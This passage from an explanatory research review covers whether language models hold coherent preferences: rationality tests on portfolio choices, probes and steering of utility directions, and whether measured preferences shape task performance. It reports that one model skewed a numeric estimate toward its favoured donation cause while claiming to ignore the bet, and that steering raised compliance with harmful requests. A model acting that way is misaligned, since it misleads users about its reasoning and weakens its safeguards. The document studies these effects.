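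To remove position bias, they asked the questions in both orders and took half the difference between the two logit gaps. In the earlier example, the model's logits favour tea over coffee by 1 and the first-listed drink by 3. The first drink therefore leads by 4 when it is tea and by 2 when it is coffee. Half the difference is 1, which is the model's true preference for tea. Averaging the model's choices instead would make the preference look weaker than it is.

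The six tests were:

- **Completeness:** How likely is the model to answer with one of the letters on offer? A model with preferential gaps can still get a perfect score.
- **Reflexivity:** When A and B are the same portfolio, does each get half the probability? The score is 1 if so, and 0 if one letter gets all of it.
- **Monotonicity:** Does the model favour a portfolio that has both a higher return and a lower risk?
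- **Transitivity:** If the model prefers A to B and B to C, does it prefer A to C?
- **Continuity:** As a portfolio changes in small steps from worse than another to better, does the model's preference switch along the way? A sudden jump also passes.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA):** Do the odds between two portfolios stay the same when a third, worse than both in return and risk, joins the list?

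All 12 models scored 1.000 on monotonicity and continuity, and ten scored above 0.96 on completeness. The table gives the other three scores and β, an estimate of how strongly each model avoids risk.

| Model | Reflexivity | Transitivity | IIA | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.001 | 0.983 | 0.322 | 0.003 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.014 | 0.957 | 0.644 | 0.003 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.000 | 0.968 | 0.122 | 0.004 |
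| Ministral 3 8B | 0.088 | 0.994 | 0.824 | 0.011 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.797 | 0.986 | 0.327 | 0.008 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.994 | 0.920 | 0.009 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.269 | 1.000 | 0.763 | 0.005 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.072 | 0.857 | 0.498 | 0.004 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.503 | 0.005 |
| GPT-4o | 0.009 | 1.000 | 0.301 | 0.007 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 0.008 | 1.000 | 0.586 | 0.004 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.000 | 0.987 | 0.802 | 0.004 |

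### The order holds, but the strength shifts

A random chooser would score about 0.5 on transitivity, so all 12 models clearly follow an order. (The paper's text gives the lowest score as 0.957, but its table shows 0.857 for Claude 4.5 Haiku.)

But this is an easy test of transitivity. Two numbers describe each portfolio completely, whereas a model comparing a kayak with a carbon tax has no such numbers. A model that looked only at expected return would score almost perfectly on both transitivity and monotonicity. In a third of the pairs in the transitivity test, one portfolio was better in both return and risk, and the seven open models never got these pairs wrong.

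Nine of the 12 models scored below 0.1 on reflexivity, meaning they nearly always gave the same letter when the portfolios were identical. Buchanan and Foster argue that this does no economic harm, because the investor ends up with the same portfolio either way. However, their appendix shows that position also affects choices between different portfolios. When one portfolio had the higher return and the other the lower risk, the open models picked the same position in both orders 14% of the time. When the two portfolios were about equally good, the models did so 42% of the time.

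The IIA score depends on how much the odds change when the third portfolio appears:

IIA score = 2 / (1 + factor by which the odds change)

Suppose a model favours A over B at odds of 30 to 1, and the odds drop to 2 to 1 when a useless third option is added. The odds have changed by a factor of 15, which gives a score of 0.125, about the same as Gemma 4's average. The model still prefers A to B, so it doesn't violate menu-independence, which only requires that the preference doesn't reverse. Buchanan and Foster conclude that the order of the models' preferences is fairly stable, but that their strength is not, and that this instability affects choices only when a model likes two options almost equally.

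A model can also get a higher IIA score just by having smaller logits. If all the logits in the example were a quarter of the size, the model would still prefer A in both cases, but its score would be 0.67. This may partly explain why Llama 3.1 8B scored highest, since its logits responded least to differences between portfolios. Buchanan and Foster later trained this model to have the same attitude to risk at three logit scales. Its score was 0.948 at the smallest scale, 0.857 at twice that scale, and 0.496 at four times that scale. The scores are therefore a poor guide to which models are most consistent.

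### Indifference curves for risk and return

To estimate β, Buchanan and Foster fitted this utility function to each model's choices or logits:

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

An investor who values a return of x at x − βx² has an expected utility of μ − β(σ² + μ²), where μ is the portfolio's expected return and σ is the standard deviation of its return, both in percent. This follows because the average of x² is σ² + μ². The investor considers only the expected return when β is zero and avoids risk when β is positive.

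Suppose portfolio S has an expected return of 10% and a standard deviation of 30%, while portfolio R has 14% and 40%. The sum σ² + μ² is 1,000 for S and 1,796 for R. Then:

- If β is 0.003, as for Qwen 3 14B, S is worth 10 − 3.0 = 7.0 and R is worth 14 − 5.4 = 8.6, so the model should choose R.
- If β is 0.008, as for Gemma 2 9B, S is worth 10 − 8.0 = 2.0 and R is worth 14 − 14.4 = −0.4, so it should choose S.

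The preference switches at β = 4/796, or about 0.005. All 12 models had a positive β, so all of them avoided risk to some degree.

Buchanan and Foster also compared S directly with the other portfolios on the grid. The model ranked some above S and others below it, and the boundary between the two groups is an indifference curve. The curve sloped upwards for all six open models they plotted, because the models accepted more risk only for a higher return.

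The fitted formula gives the curve a slope of 2βσ/(1 − 2βμ). At portfolio S, a model with β = 0.003 needs about 0.19 points of extra return for each extra point of standard deviation, and a model with β = 0.008 needs about 0.57. The slope increases with σ, so each additional point of standard deviation requires more extra return than the last.

These curves are better evidence of a trade-off than the monotonicity and transitivity scores, because a model that ignored risk would have a flat curve. The designers of the small networks set an exchange rate between juices, but no developer is reported to have set one between risk and return. The models may have learned one from financial writing, which often describes investments with the same two numbers.

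The formula is only an approximation, though. It explained between 89% and 98% of the variation in the open models' logit gaps on pairs that Buchanan and Foster had selected to make β easy to estimate, but only 48% to 71% on random pairs. The estimates of β were similar in both cases. The formula also implies that raising a return beyond 1/(2β) makes it less valuable. For Ministral 3, a return of 60% would be worse than one of 45%.

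### Changes in wording and reasoning

The estimates of β also depend on how the question is worded. For Llama 3.1 8B, β was 0.0091 with the original wording, 0.0058 when Buchanan and Foster replaced some words with neutral synonyms, and 0.00015 when they listed the numbers in a compact format. The model should therefore choose the safer portfolio S in the first two cases and the riskier portfolio R in the third. Its estimates varied by a factor of about 60, compared with a factor of about four across the 12 models. Other models' estimates varied less with wording. Gemma 4's, for example, stayed between 0.0044 and 0.0050.

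When Buchanan and Foster told four of the smaller models to explain their choice before giving it, position bias grew in all four, even relative to how strongly the models responded to the expected return. The estimated β rose for two and fell for the other two.

Reasoning may help other models more. Andrews cites 2026 work by Tak and colleagues, who found widespread violations of the conditions for expected utility, but fewer in models that use additional reasoning tokens. The portfolio results don't show whether such models have more stable attitudes to risk, because none of the 12 models tested were reasoning models.

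### Training a model to take more risk

Buchanan and Foster then trained Llama 3.1 8B to adopt an attitude to risk that they had chosen. They trained one version with a target β of 0.0001, which means near indifference to risk, and another with a target of 0.0045. For each pair of portfolios, they calculated the logit gap that the target utility function required and trained the model to bring its own gap closer to it. The training also penalised position bias, changes in the odds when a worse third option appeared, and preference cycles.

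On new pairs of portfolios, the estimates of β were 0.000087 and 0.00456. The paper claims that both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals, but each target is more than three of the paper's reported standard errors from the estimate. These differences are too small to change most choices. For example, both versions should choose portfolio R over S, as their targets imply, whereas the original model should choose S.

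Position bias almost disappeared in both versions, with reflexivity scores of 0.994 and 0.987. The version with the lower β also improved on the other two tests, scoring 1.000 on transitivity and 0.948 on IIA. The version with the higher β did worse than the original model on both tests. It scored 0.800 on IIA and 0.958 on transitivity, violating transitivity in 5 of 120 chains even though its training had penalised cycles. An earlier version with the same target and a simpler training objective had scored 0.999 on transitivity but only 0.587 on IIA.

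The new pairs used the same kind of question as the training pairs. The original model's β fell by a factor of about 60 when the numbers appeared in a compact list, so showing that the trained versions' new attitudes to risk are more stable would require testing them with other wordings too.

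## Can a utility be found inside the network?

The formula in the last section fits many choices between portfolios, but a model could make the same choices by following a collection of unrelated habits. Researchers use linear probes to look for a utility in a model's internal activity, and steering to test whether that utility affects the model's choices.

### From choices to a direction

Gilg and colleagues tried both on Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. They collected 6,000 tasks, including ordinary requests from users, maths problems and harmful requests. Their procedure has six steps:

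1. Show the model two tasks in random order and let it complete the one it chooses.
2. Fit a utility for each task to many of these choices.
3. Give the model each task alone and record its internal activity at the end of the request, before it answers.
4. Fit a linear probe that predicts the utilities from this activity.
5. Test the probe on new tasks.
6. Add the probe's direction to the activity while the model chooses between two tasks, and check whether its choices change.

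In Gemma, the activity at each point consists of 5,376 numbers. Suppose there were only two, x and y, and the probe's score were 0.5x − 0.2y. A task that produces the activity (4, 5) scores 1. The probe's direction is (0.5, −0.2), and adding it twice moves the activity to (5, 4.6), which scores 1.58. Adding the direction to steer the model always raises the probe's score, so we can tell whether the direction affects the model only from its choices.

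On new tasks, the probe's scores had a correlation of 0.867 with the utilities for Gemma and 0.943 for Qwen.

### Liking maths or recognising it?

A probe can score this well without detecting the model's preferences. Suppose half the tasks are maths problems, with an average utility of 1, and the rest have an average utility of −1. Within each half, utilities have a standard deviation of 0.5. If a probe detected only whether a task was a maths problem, its output would have a correlation of 0.89 with the utilities, slightly higher than Gemma's figure.

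Such a probe is descriptive because it detects the type of task. An evaluative probe detects how favourably the model regards the task in its current situation. Their scores can diverge when the model's preferences change. For example, if an instruction makes the model dislike maths, a descriptive probe for maths will still give maths problems high scores.

Leaving out a whole topic makes the test harder for a descriptive probe, because a probe fitted without any maths problems can't have learned that maths problems have high utilities. Gilg and colleagues sorted the tasks into 14 topics and predicted the utilities in each topic with a probe fitted to the other 13. The correlations fell only to 0.834 for Gemma and 0.872 for Qwen. But a descriptive probe could still learn from, say, coding tasks that problems with a definite answer have high utilities.

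The probes also outperform a baseline fitted to a separate network that only encodes text, and the margin is wider on new topics. This makes it less likely that the content of the tasks fully explains the probes' performance, although Gemma and Qwen may represent that content in more detail than the text encoder does.

### Changing what the model likes

A stronger control changes the model's preferences while keeping the tasks the same. Gilg and colleagues added instructions such as "You adore cheese" or "You hate cheese", and measured how much each instruction changed the probe's scores and the model's choices. For tasks about the subject of the instruction, the two changes correlated at about 0.95.

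A probe could pass this test just by detecting that the prompt praises something the task mentions, so the researchers also gave the model conflicting preferences. For example, they told it that it loved cheese but found maths tedious, then offered it maths problems about cheese. The instruction doesn't specify which preference should take priority, but changes in the probe's scores still correlated at 0.88 with changes in the model's choices.

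In another test, they gave each model a ten-sentence biography and changed only one sentence, so that the character found talks about AI either fascinating or dull. Both versions mention the talks, so a probe that only detected the topic would not distinguish them. The task matching the changed sentence ranked first out of 50 in 36 of 40 comparisons for Gemma and 26 of 28 for Qwen.

In one control, the researchers had the model play an evil character. They paired 500 harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topics and supplied an answer that carried out each request. At the end of the answer, Gemma's probe scored the harmful requests an average of 4.52 points lower than the harmless ones when the model was the assistant, but 1.15 points higher when it played the evil character. The text-only baseline still scored harmful requests lower with the evil character, though the gap shrank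 from 3.23 points to 1.01.

This reversal occurred only in Gemma and only after the answer. At the end of the request, where the researchers had fitted the probe, the gap shrank in both models but didn't change sign. The text-only baseline's scores also reversed in another test, when a prompt told the model to lie, so the baseline isn't purely descriptive. The controls are good evidence that the probe responds to preferences as well as topics, but they don't show that it measures only value.

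### Steering the choice

To test whether the probe's direction affects Gemma's choices, Gilg and colleagues added it to the model's activity while the model read one task and subtracted it while the model read the other. They tested 150 pairs of tasks in both orders. When the change was 6% of the average size of the activity, Gemma chose the task with the added direction about 99% of the time. When they reversed the direction, Gemma chose that same task about 1% of the time. A random direction of the same size had no effect.

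The researchers chose the 6% limit after seeing the results, so they call the range exploratory. Choosing the limit afterward is unlikely to explain such a large effect, particularly since the random direction had no effect.

The same method failed in Qwen, even though its probe was more accurate. In a pilot with ten pairs, steering at a strength of 5% changed the choice rate by at most 6 percentage points, compared with 94 points in Gemma. Steering up to 40 times stronger changed the rate by at most 17 points. Qwen sends each token through only some of its internal components, which may make steering at a single layer less effective.

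Even in Gemma, reading preferences and changing them worked best at different layers. The probe was most accurate at layer 32, while steering worked best at layer 23 and had little effect after layer 26.

### Other characters and the same direction

Gilg and colleagues also had Gemma play six characters, including a mathematician, a slacker and the evil character. They measured each character's preferences separately, then took the probe they had fitted to the assistant and applied it to each character.

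The probe predicted the utilities of all six other characters better than the assistant's own utilities did, which shouldn't happen if it measured only what the assistant would prefer. The evil character's utilities had a correlation of −0.146 with the assistant's, but +0.243 with the probe's scores. The probe's prediction is still weak, accounting for about 6% of the variation in the evil character's utilities.

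Steering worked much better, with the assistant's direction moving the six characters' choices from about 5% to 95% on average. It could also make the evil character choose a harmless task over a harmful one, which counts against the idea that the direction simply makes the model follow its character's instructions. But Gilg and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out every explanation based on how prominent a task is in the prompt.

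The characters share only part of their representation. A probe fitted to one of the six characters and run on a second character's activity produced scores that had an average correlation of 0.67 with the first character's utilities and only 0.43 with the second's.

The researchers also trained a version of Qwen to be sadistic, rather than just telling it to play a sadistic character. The assistant's probe had a correlation of −0.10 with the sadistic version's utilities, and a probe fitted to the sadistic version had a correlation of 0.05 with the assistant's. But in the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, the assistant's probe beat the baseline for all 11 characters that other researchers had trained, so it's unclear when training a new character preserves the old direction.

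Steering along the direction affects more than choices between tasks. In open-ended conversations, it raised the evil character's average evilness rating from 3.14 to 4.9, while the assistant's stayed near the minimum of 1. But it raised the assistant's compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 65%. The direction may therefore partly represent willingness to carry out a request, which would affect choices between tasks without being a general measure of value.

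### Good, true and yes

Some neuroscientists think the brain converts different rewards into a "common currency" to compare them. *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* (Lu, Song and Wang, 2025) looked for something similar in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and seven other models.

Researchers asked the model whether it supported or opposed 175 statements, such as "Abortion should be a legal option." On a subset with roughly equal numbers of supporting and opposing answers, they used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the model's internal activity varies most. Unlike a probe, this method doesn't fit the direction to the model's answers. At layer 28 of 48, the direction accounted for 26.3% of the variation in activity, and positions along it had a correlation of 0.892 with the model's answers.

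The same direction closely matched one that separates positive from negative words (a correlation of 0.964) and one that separates true from false claims about alphabetical order (0.995). Correlations this high are easier to get when the items form two distinct groups, because any direction that separates the groups will place the items similarly.

Steering along the direction also changed how the model judged the tone of news headlines. With steering strength ranging from −1 to 1, the effect had a slope of 0.80 when the model chose between words such as "correct" and "incorrect". For neutral pairs such as "apple" and "banana", the slope was 0.03, not significantly different from zero.

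Lu and colleagues conclude that the models judge what is good and what is true along a shared dimension. But they recorded the models' activity just before the answer, and their main tasks each had an approving answer, such as "support", "positive" or "right". The dimension could therefore represent a readiness to approve. They acknowledge this possibility by calling it the Valence-Assent Axis, where valence means how good or bad something is.

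The word test also suggests that the direction doesn't carry each option's utility. Lu and colleagues added the same amount to the activity throughout the prompt, including both words. If this raised the value of both words equally, the preference between them shouldn't change. But the model's preference shifted towards the positive word, as it would if steering made positive answers more likely.

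Gilg and colleagues' direction also separates true from false statements, by 1.9 standard deviations in Gemma and 1.27 in Qwen. Telling Gemma it was a compulsive liar reversed the order, so the direction isn't a fixed truth detector. It could reflect a preference for accurate statements or mix preference with agreement.

### Pain, pleasure and points

Bianco and Shiller (2026), in *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, studied a simpler choice in Gemma-2-9B-it. They told the model to maximise its points by picking 1, 2 or 3, with each number worth that many points. Some prompts added that picking 3 would cause pain, and others that picking 2 would bring pleasure.

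Without any added pain or pleasure, the model always picked 3. When 3 came with pain, it almost never picked it, even if the pain was only 1 out of 10. It picked 2 about 98% of the time when the prompt gave the pleasure as a number, but only 0.25% of the time when the prompt described it in words. A model that balanced points against pain and pleasure should respond more to their intensity than to whether the prompt used numbers or words.

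A probe distinguished pain prompts from pleasure prompts perfectly from the earliest layers. A baseline that only counted words scored 0.741, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. That baseline seems too weak, because one set of prompts contains the word "pain" and the other "pleasure", so counting either word would separate them perfectly. The researchers also fitted and tested their probes on the same prompts. The perfect score therefore shows only that the model's activity differs between the two kinds of prompt.

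Bianco and Shiller steered the model using its average activity on pleasure prompts minus its average activity on pain prompts. Before steering, the logit for 2 was 1.25 higher than the logit for 3, which gives 2 a 78% chance between those two answers. Strong steering at layer 15 raised the gap by 0.94 or lowered it by 1.56, depending on the sign of the steering, which changed the chance of 2 to about 90% or 42%.

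Steering with the same strength along the direction that directly favours the answer 2 over 3 changed the gap by +49.8 or −59.2. The method can therefore move the answer, so a faulty setup doesn't explain the much smaller effect of the pain-pleasure direction. At layer 13, the pain-pleasure direction had the opposite effect, and removing it at layer 15 reduced the gap only from 1.25 to 1.125.

The experiment covers only the first 16 of one model's 42 layers. In those layers, the activity contains much more information about pain and pleasure than these interventions show the model using.

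### Moving the point where a gamble becomes attractive

Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, steered Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct's choices between a guaranteed 50 tokens and a gamble with a 50% chance of n tokens and a 50% chance of nothing. An agent that maximised its average winnings would switch to the gamble when n passed 100. The model switched at about 125.

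The researchers varied n, labelled each trial by whether the model chose the gamble, and fitted a probe to predict the label from the model's activity at layer 48. The probe was right on 82% of new trials from their preference experiments. They could set the switching point anywhere from about 30 to 200 tokens, with an average error of about 2 tokens, by adjusting how strongly they steered the model along the probe's direction.

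This was more precise than ordinary instructions. Describing the agent as "barely risky" had no effect, while "slightly risky" moved the switching point to between 20 and 25 tokens. Fan and colleagues also used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the first one's activity into features people can label. Strengthening two risk-related features moved the switching point to about 75 tokens, or to between 65 and 70 at a higher setting.

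Precise control doesn't show that steering changed the model's attitude to risk, however. Suppose an agent values x tokens at x^a. It is indifferent between the two options when

0.5 × n^a = 50^a

A switching point of 125 gives a value of about 0.76 for a, and one of 200 gives 0.5, so both fit a risk-averse agent. But no positive value of a gives a switching point of 30. An agent that takes the gamble at n = 30 gives up a guaranteed 50 tokens for a chance of 30, so it does worse even if it wins. Liking risk can't explain this if the agent always prefers more tokens to fewer.

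The way the researchers fitted the probe suggests two other explanations. The model mostly chose the gamble when the prize was large, so the probe may have learned to detect large prizes, and steering may make the model treat a prize as larger than it is. The probe may also have detected that the model was about to answer "risky". Fitting the probe to trials with the same prize but different instructions about risk could distinguish these explanations from a change in attitude to risk.

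### One scale for every option?

A successful probe shows that a weighted sum of the network's activity can predict the utilities fitted to its choices, but not that the network uses that information. The value network of Song and colleagues, for example, had no effect on choices.

A successful steering test proves that changing the network's activity in a given direction changes its choices, but not that the direction represents value. *Behavioral and Representational Evidence of Binomial Ordering Preferences in Large Language Models* (2026) applies probes and steering to preferences about word order, such as "salt and pepper" over "pepper and salt". Finding a direction that controls word order wouldn't mean the model assigns the two phrases different values.

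Passing both tests doesn't show that a network compares options on a single scale. Suppose a network assigns no values to tasks and follows two rules: choose maths over fiction, and choose fiction over harmful requests. A probe could still predict its choices from the topics. Steering could still work by making the network's activity for a story more like its activity for a maths problem, which would trigger the first rule.

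If choices depend only on the difference between options in a common utility, raising one option should have the same effect as lowering the other by the same amount. When Gilg and colleagues steered only one of two harmless tasks, lowering it reliably stopped Gemma from choosing it, but raising it made Gemma only slightly more likely to choose it. They suggest that Gemma already values most harmless tasks highly, leaving little room for an increase. If so, equal steps along the direction don't produce equal changes in utility.

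The amount of steering needed to reverse a choice should also depend only on the gap in utility. If a maths problem has a utility 1 higher than a story, and a coding task has a utility 1 higher than an essay, the same amount of steering should make each pair a tie. Testing many such pairs would show whether the direction represents the same utility scale across different kinds of tasks.

Another test, removing the direction, gave evidence against a single essential utility. When Gilg and colleagues removed it from Gemma's activity, the model's usual choice stayed the same in 98% to 99% of pairs. Removing random directions changed more choices. The network may store the same information elsewhere, since new probes fitted after the removal still predicted utilities well on familiar topics. But those probes did much worse on topics left out of the fit, so the removed direction is the one that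 generalises best across topics, even though Gemma can choose without it.

The researchers also looked at what Gemma stores once it has read both tasks. They showed it the same pair in the opposite order and copied the activity from the end of that prompt into the original one. In a follow-up with 200 prompts, this reversed about 84% of the choices. When they replaced both tasks with unrelated ones before copying the activity, it still reversed about 31%. So by this stage, Gemma is partly storing which position to choose, regardless of which task is there.

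## Do measured preferences predict what an agent does?

A utility fitted to forced choices describes how a model chooses between two options. The steering experiments in the last section changed which tasks Gemma chose, but those were still choices between two options. A harder test is whether a model that ranks saving 60 giant pandas above saving one cockroach writes a better essay when the prize is saving the pandas.

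### Prizes for good writing

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Yujun Zhou and Christopher Ackerman ran this test on seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Qwen3.6 Plus. They first asked each model to choose between outcomes in four domains. Three domains covered saving some number of people of a given religion, people from a given country, and animals of a given species, and the fourth covered policy proposals. Fitted utilities predicted held-out choices with 94.4% accuracy on average, and the lowest of the 28 scores (one per model in each domain) was 88.9%. Utilities also rose almost perfectly with the number saved.

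The models then wrote persuasive essays, grant proposal abstracts and technical incident reports, and translated passages from Chinese to English. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's text won. Each comparison used two prompts that differed only in this outcome, which came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one prompt and the bottom third in the other. Three other language models judged the two texts in both orders without seeing either outcome.

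The researchers also tested whether other changes to the prompt affected quality:

| Comparison | Win rate of the first text, without ties | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranked prize or low-ranked prize | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Told to make a maximum effort or not | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| Told it is "world-class" or "skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful prize or no prize | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

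The effort instruction significantly improved the writing in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, while the high-ranked prize did so in none. A small effect is still possible, since the confidence interval includes the high-ranked prize winning up to 53.6% of the time. But more than half of the 8,400 comparisons between high- and low-ranked prizes were ties, so even an effect of that size would change few results.

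### What the controls rule out

Telling the models to try harder produced better texts, so they weren't already writing as well as they could. On many tasks, the same instruction wouldn't improve the results. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a forum post about the same experiments, reports that a strong effort prompt didn't raise scores on standard tests of science, maths and coding. If a prize had no effect on those scores, that would reveal little about what the models want, because they may already be doing their best.

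The models wrote no better when the prize was saving a thousand lives than when there was no prize. This is evidence against the possibility that they try equally hard for any good prize. An agent that wants to save lives and loses nothing by trying should do its best for one life as well as for a thousand, even if saving one person ranks in the bottom third, but it should write better for either than for no prize. The models also had room to improve when the prize was funding for a children's hospital, which was the prize in both versions of the effort test.

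Letting the models reason before writing their essays made no difference, so a lack of time to consider the prize doesn't explain the result. The win rate also didn't rise reliably with the gap in utility between the two prizes. It was highest, at 57.3%, in the 10% of comparisons with the largest gaps, but *Do LLMs Have Desires?* attributes this to worse writing for disliked policies, not better writing for preferred ones.

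That exception suggests that a model's dislikes may affect its writing even if its likes don't. The harmful prizes, such as research into bioweapons that target ethnic groups, also made the writing worse. Zhou and Ackerman attribute this to post-training against harmful content. They chose these prizes without measuring how each model ranked them, so the experiment can't show whether writing quality falls with the prize's utility or only when the prompt mentions something the model was trained to avoid.

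The models may not have believed in the prizes. A commenter on the forum post raised this, and the reply was that harmful prizes affected the writing in the same competition format, and that the models expressed belief much more often than suspicion in their written reasoning. The first point is weak, because a mention of bioweapons could disrupt a model's writing even if the model thinks the competition is fictional. The written reasoning is better evidence, but it can leave out what influences the model. This evidence makes disbelief less likely but doesn't rule it out.

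### Advice, refusals and accuracy

Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, looked at a wider range of behaviour in five unnamed frontier models. They asked each model to choose one recipient from every pair in a list of 72 possible donation recipients. The resulting rankings correlated at 0.91 to 0.92 with rankings that the models gave directly for 36 of the recipients.

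When a user asked which of two recipients to support, the models' advice closely followed their measured preferences, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. But this question is very similar to asking the models which recipient they prefer, and the prompt described the decision as subjective.

The refusals are more informative, because nobody asked the models to express a preference by refusing. All five refused more often when the question involved recipients they ranked lower, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83. This doesn't prove that the preferences caused the refusals, since a model might both rank a recipient low and refuse questions about it because the recipient is controversial.

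Preferences had much less effect on how accurately the models answered questions. The researchers used BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, and told the models that correct answers would help the user win money for a particular recipient. Two models were more accurate when they preferred the recipient, one tended to be less accurate, and two showed no significant relationship.

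One model's preferences had a correlation of 0.64 with its accuracy, but its accuracy ranged only from 88.9% for the recipients it liked least to 89.5% for those it liked most. A correlation can be high when the effect is tiny, because it measures how closely the points follow a trend, not how steep the trend is. Here, each point was an average over 9,427 questions, which removed much of the noise.

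The researchers found no significant effects on two sets of complex tasks in which the models used tools such as web search and a programming language. GAIA tests general assistants, and Cybench tests the ability to solve cybersecurity challenges. Each model attempted 53 GAIA tasks and 16 Cybench tasks five times for each of its five most and five least preferred recipients, which gives 1,325 GAIA attempts and 400 Cybench attempts for each group of recipients. If a model solved half the tasks and its attempts were independent, its success rates for the two groups would have to differ by about 4 percentage points on GAIA, or 7 on Cybench, to be statistically significant. An effect as small as the one on BoolQ would therefore go undetected.

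Slama and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful may suppress the influence of their preferences, particularly when the prompt presents the task as helping a user. The preferences may instead be only learned associations, which produce consistent answers but don't motivate anything. Both explanations predict orderly rankings with little effect on performance, and neither experiment distinguishes between them. Testing the same model before and after different amounts of helpfulness training could.

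### Estimates and random picks

Preferences seem to have more influence when a task leaves the answer open. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate quantities such as the total number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet that would send a donation to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold, and to a bad cause if it fell on the other. Most models' estimates shifted towards the side that favoured the good cause.

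In one example, the good cause would receive the donation only if Claude Opus 4.6 estimated fewer than 40 million spots. A summary of its reasoning shows estimates of 54 million, 52.6 million, 48 million, 41 million and finally 36 million, along with repeated claims that it was ignoring the bet.

The models could bring about their preferred outcome more easily in this experiment, because changing one number decides where the donation goes, while better writing only improves the chance of winning a competition. The alternative was also a bad cause, so the models may have been avoiding a bad outcome more than seeking a good one, as with the harmful prizes.

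Betley and colleagues also asked models to pick at random between two activities for a group of friends. GPT-5.5 more often picked activities that it had rated highly in separate conversations, with a correlation of about 0.8. The correlation fell close to zero when the model could use a coin-flipping tool. Part of the effect may come from the models trying to help the friends, since their ratings of how good each activity would be for the user also predicted their picks. In an exploratory experiment on effort, models tried harder to complete a money transfer when they favoured the recipient.

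In *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026), models chose one of two tasks and completed it. One commenter on *Do LLMs Have Desires?* cited the paper as evidence that preferences drive behaviour, because the models' reports of their motivation matched their choices. The reply was that a model's liking for a task may just be a prediction of how well it will do. The prize experiment avoids this problem by keeping the task the same and changing only the outcome.

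### Measuring preferences in the decisions themselves

A preference may predict behaviour better if researchers measure it in decisions similar to the ones they want to predict. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, asked models for the probability that a patient had a disease, and separately asked them to diagnose the patient or defer the decision. They then estimated from the models' choices how much weight each model gave to avoiding each kind of mistake.

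Suppose deferring isn't an option, and missing a disease is four times as bad as diagnosing one that isn't there. If p is the probability of disease, the expected loss is 1 − p for diagnosing it and 4p for not diagnosing it, so the model should diagnose it whenever p is above 20%. If the model's stated ratio is four to one but it diagnoses only when p is above 50%, it is treating the two mistakes as equally bad.

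Yamin and colleagues found that costs inferred from models' decisions described the models' actions substantially better than the costs the models reported. Every model they tested had trouble describing the preferences that best explained its own diagnoses.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar gap in strategic games. The models seemed to care more about others and the environment when they answered separate questions than when they played the games, where they favoured their own payoff more. Choices in one game did help predict choices in another. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* notes that personality tests measure broad traits, which predict specific behaviours only weakly even in people. A model's answers and actions may therefore differ partly because the questions don't match the situation in which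 it acts.

### From one goal to a ranking of new objects

Small agents trained by reward can also carry preferences into new situations. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to find an object, such as a red cross, in a maze. Some agents then trained on a second object. They tested 108 of these agents in mazes with two objects each, using all 276 pairs from a set of 24. Some of the objects had colours or shapes that never appeared in training.

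These agents had never chosen between objects in training, so the reward didn't determine which they should prefer. The researchers recorded which object each agent reached first in 100 mazes for each pair of objects, then fitted a score to each object using the same formula as the Bradley-Terry model. The scores correctly predicted which object an agent would reach more often in 89.7% of held-out pairs. This is strong evidence of an approximate ranking, though preferences among objects with similar scores could still be cyclic.

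The ranking depended on the order of training. Agents kept some of the value they had learned for the first object's colour and shape, even when the second object had neither. When the two objects shared a feature, the agents valued that feature more and learned less about the new feature.

Brown and Young explain these effects by modelling an agent with a few hidden values and simulating how training would change them. In a simplified version, each colour and shape has a value, and the agent reaches an object with probability sigmoid(v), where v is the sum of the object's two values. Suppose an agent values red at 3 and crosses at 0, and then trains on a red cross. It already reaches the cross 95% of the time, so valuing crosses would help it little. The sigmoid's slope is 0.045 at v = 3 and 0.25 at v = 0, so the value of crosses initially grows less than a fifth as fast as it would in an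 agent that didn't value red.

The maze agents' preferences carried over to new objects and new mazes, which shows that an acquired ranking can extend to new options. But the agents' task was still to move to an object, so the experiment doesn't test whether the ranking affects other kinds of behaviour. The language model experiment did test this, by checking whether preferences expressed in answers to questions carried over to writing essays.

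### Random errors and preference cycles

Even an agent that acts on its preferences will be hard to predict if its behaviour is very random. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of a model's error is random by giving it the same task many times. They split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one attempt to the next. The researchers call the share of total error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". A model that always gives the same wrong answer scores 0, and one whose errors average out completely scores 1.

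Across science questions, coding tasks and safety questions, the random share was larger when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Difficulty explains only part of this, because among attempts at the same question, the longer ones had a larger random share even though their accuracy was similar. However, setting a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced the random share for most models.

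In the Qwen3 family, random error (variance) made up a smaller share of total error in larger models on easy questions. On the hardest questions, the share stayed the same or rose with model size, though the rise was noisy. The share can rise even when random error falls. For example, suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10, and a larger one has 0.04 for both. The larger model has less error of both kinds, but its random share is 50%, compared with 25% for the small model.

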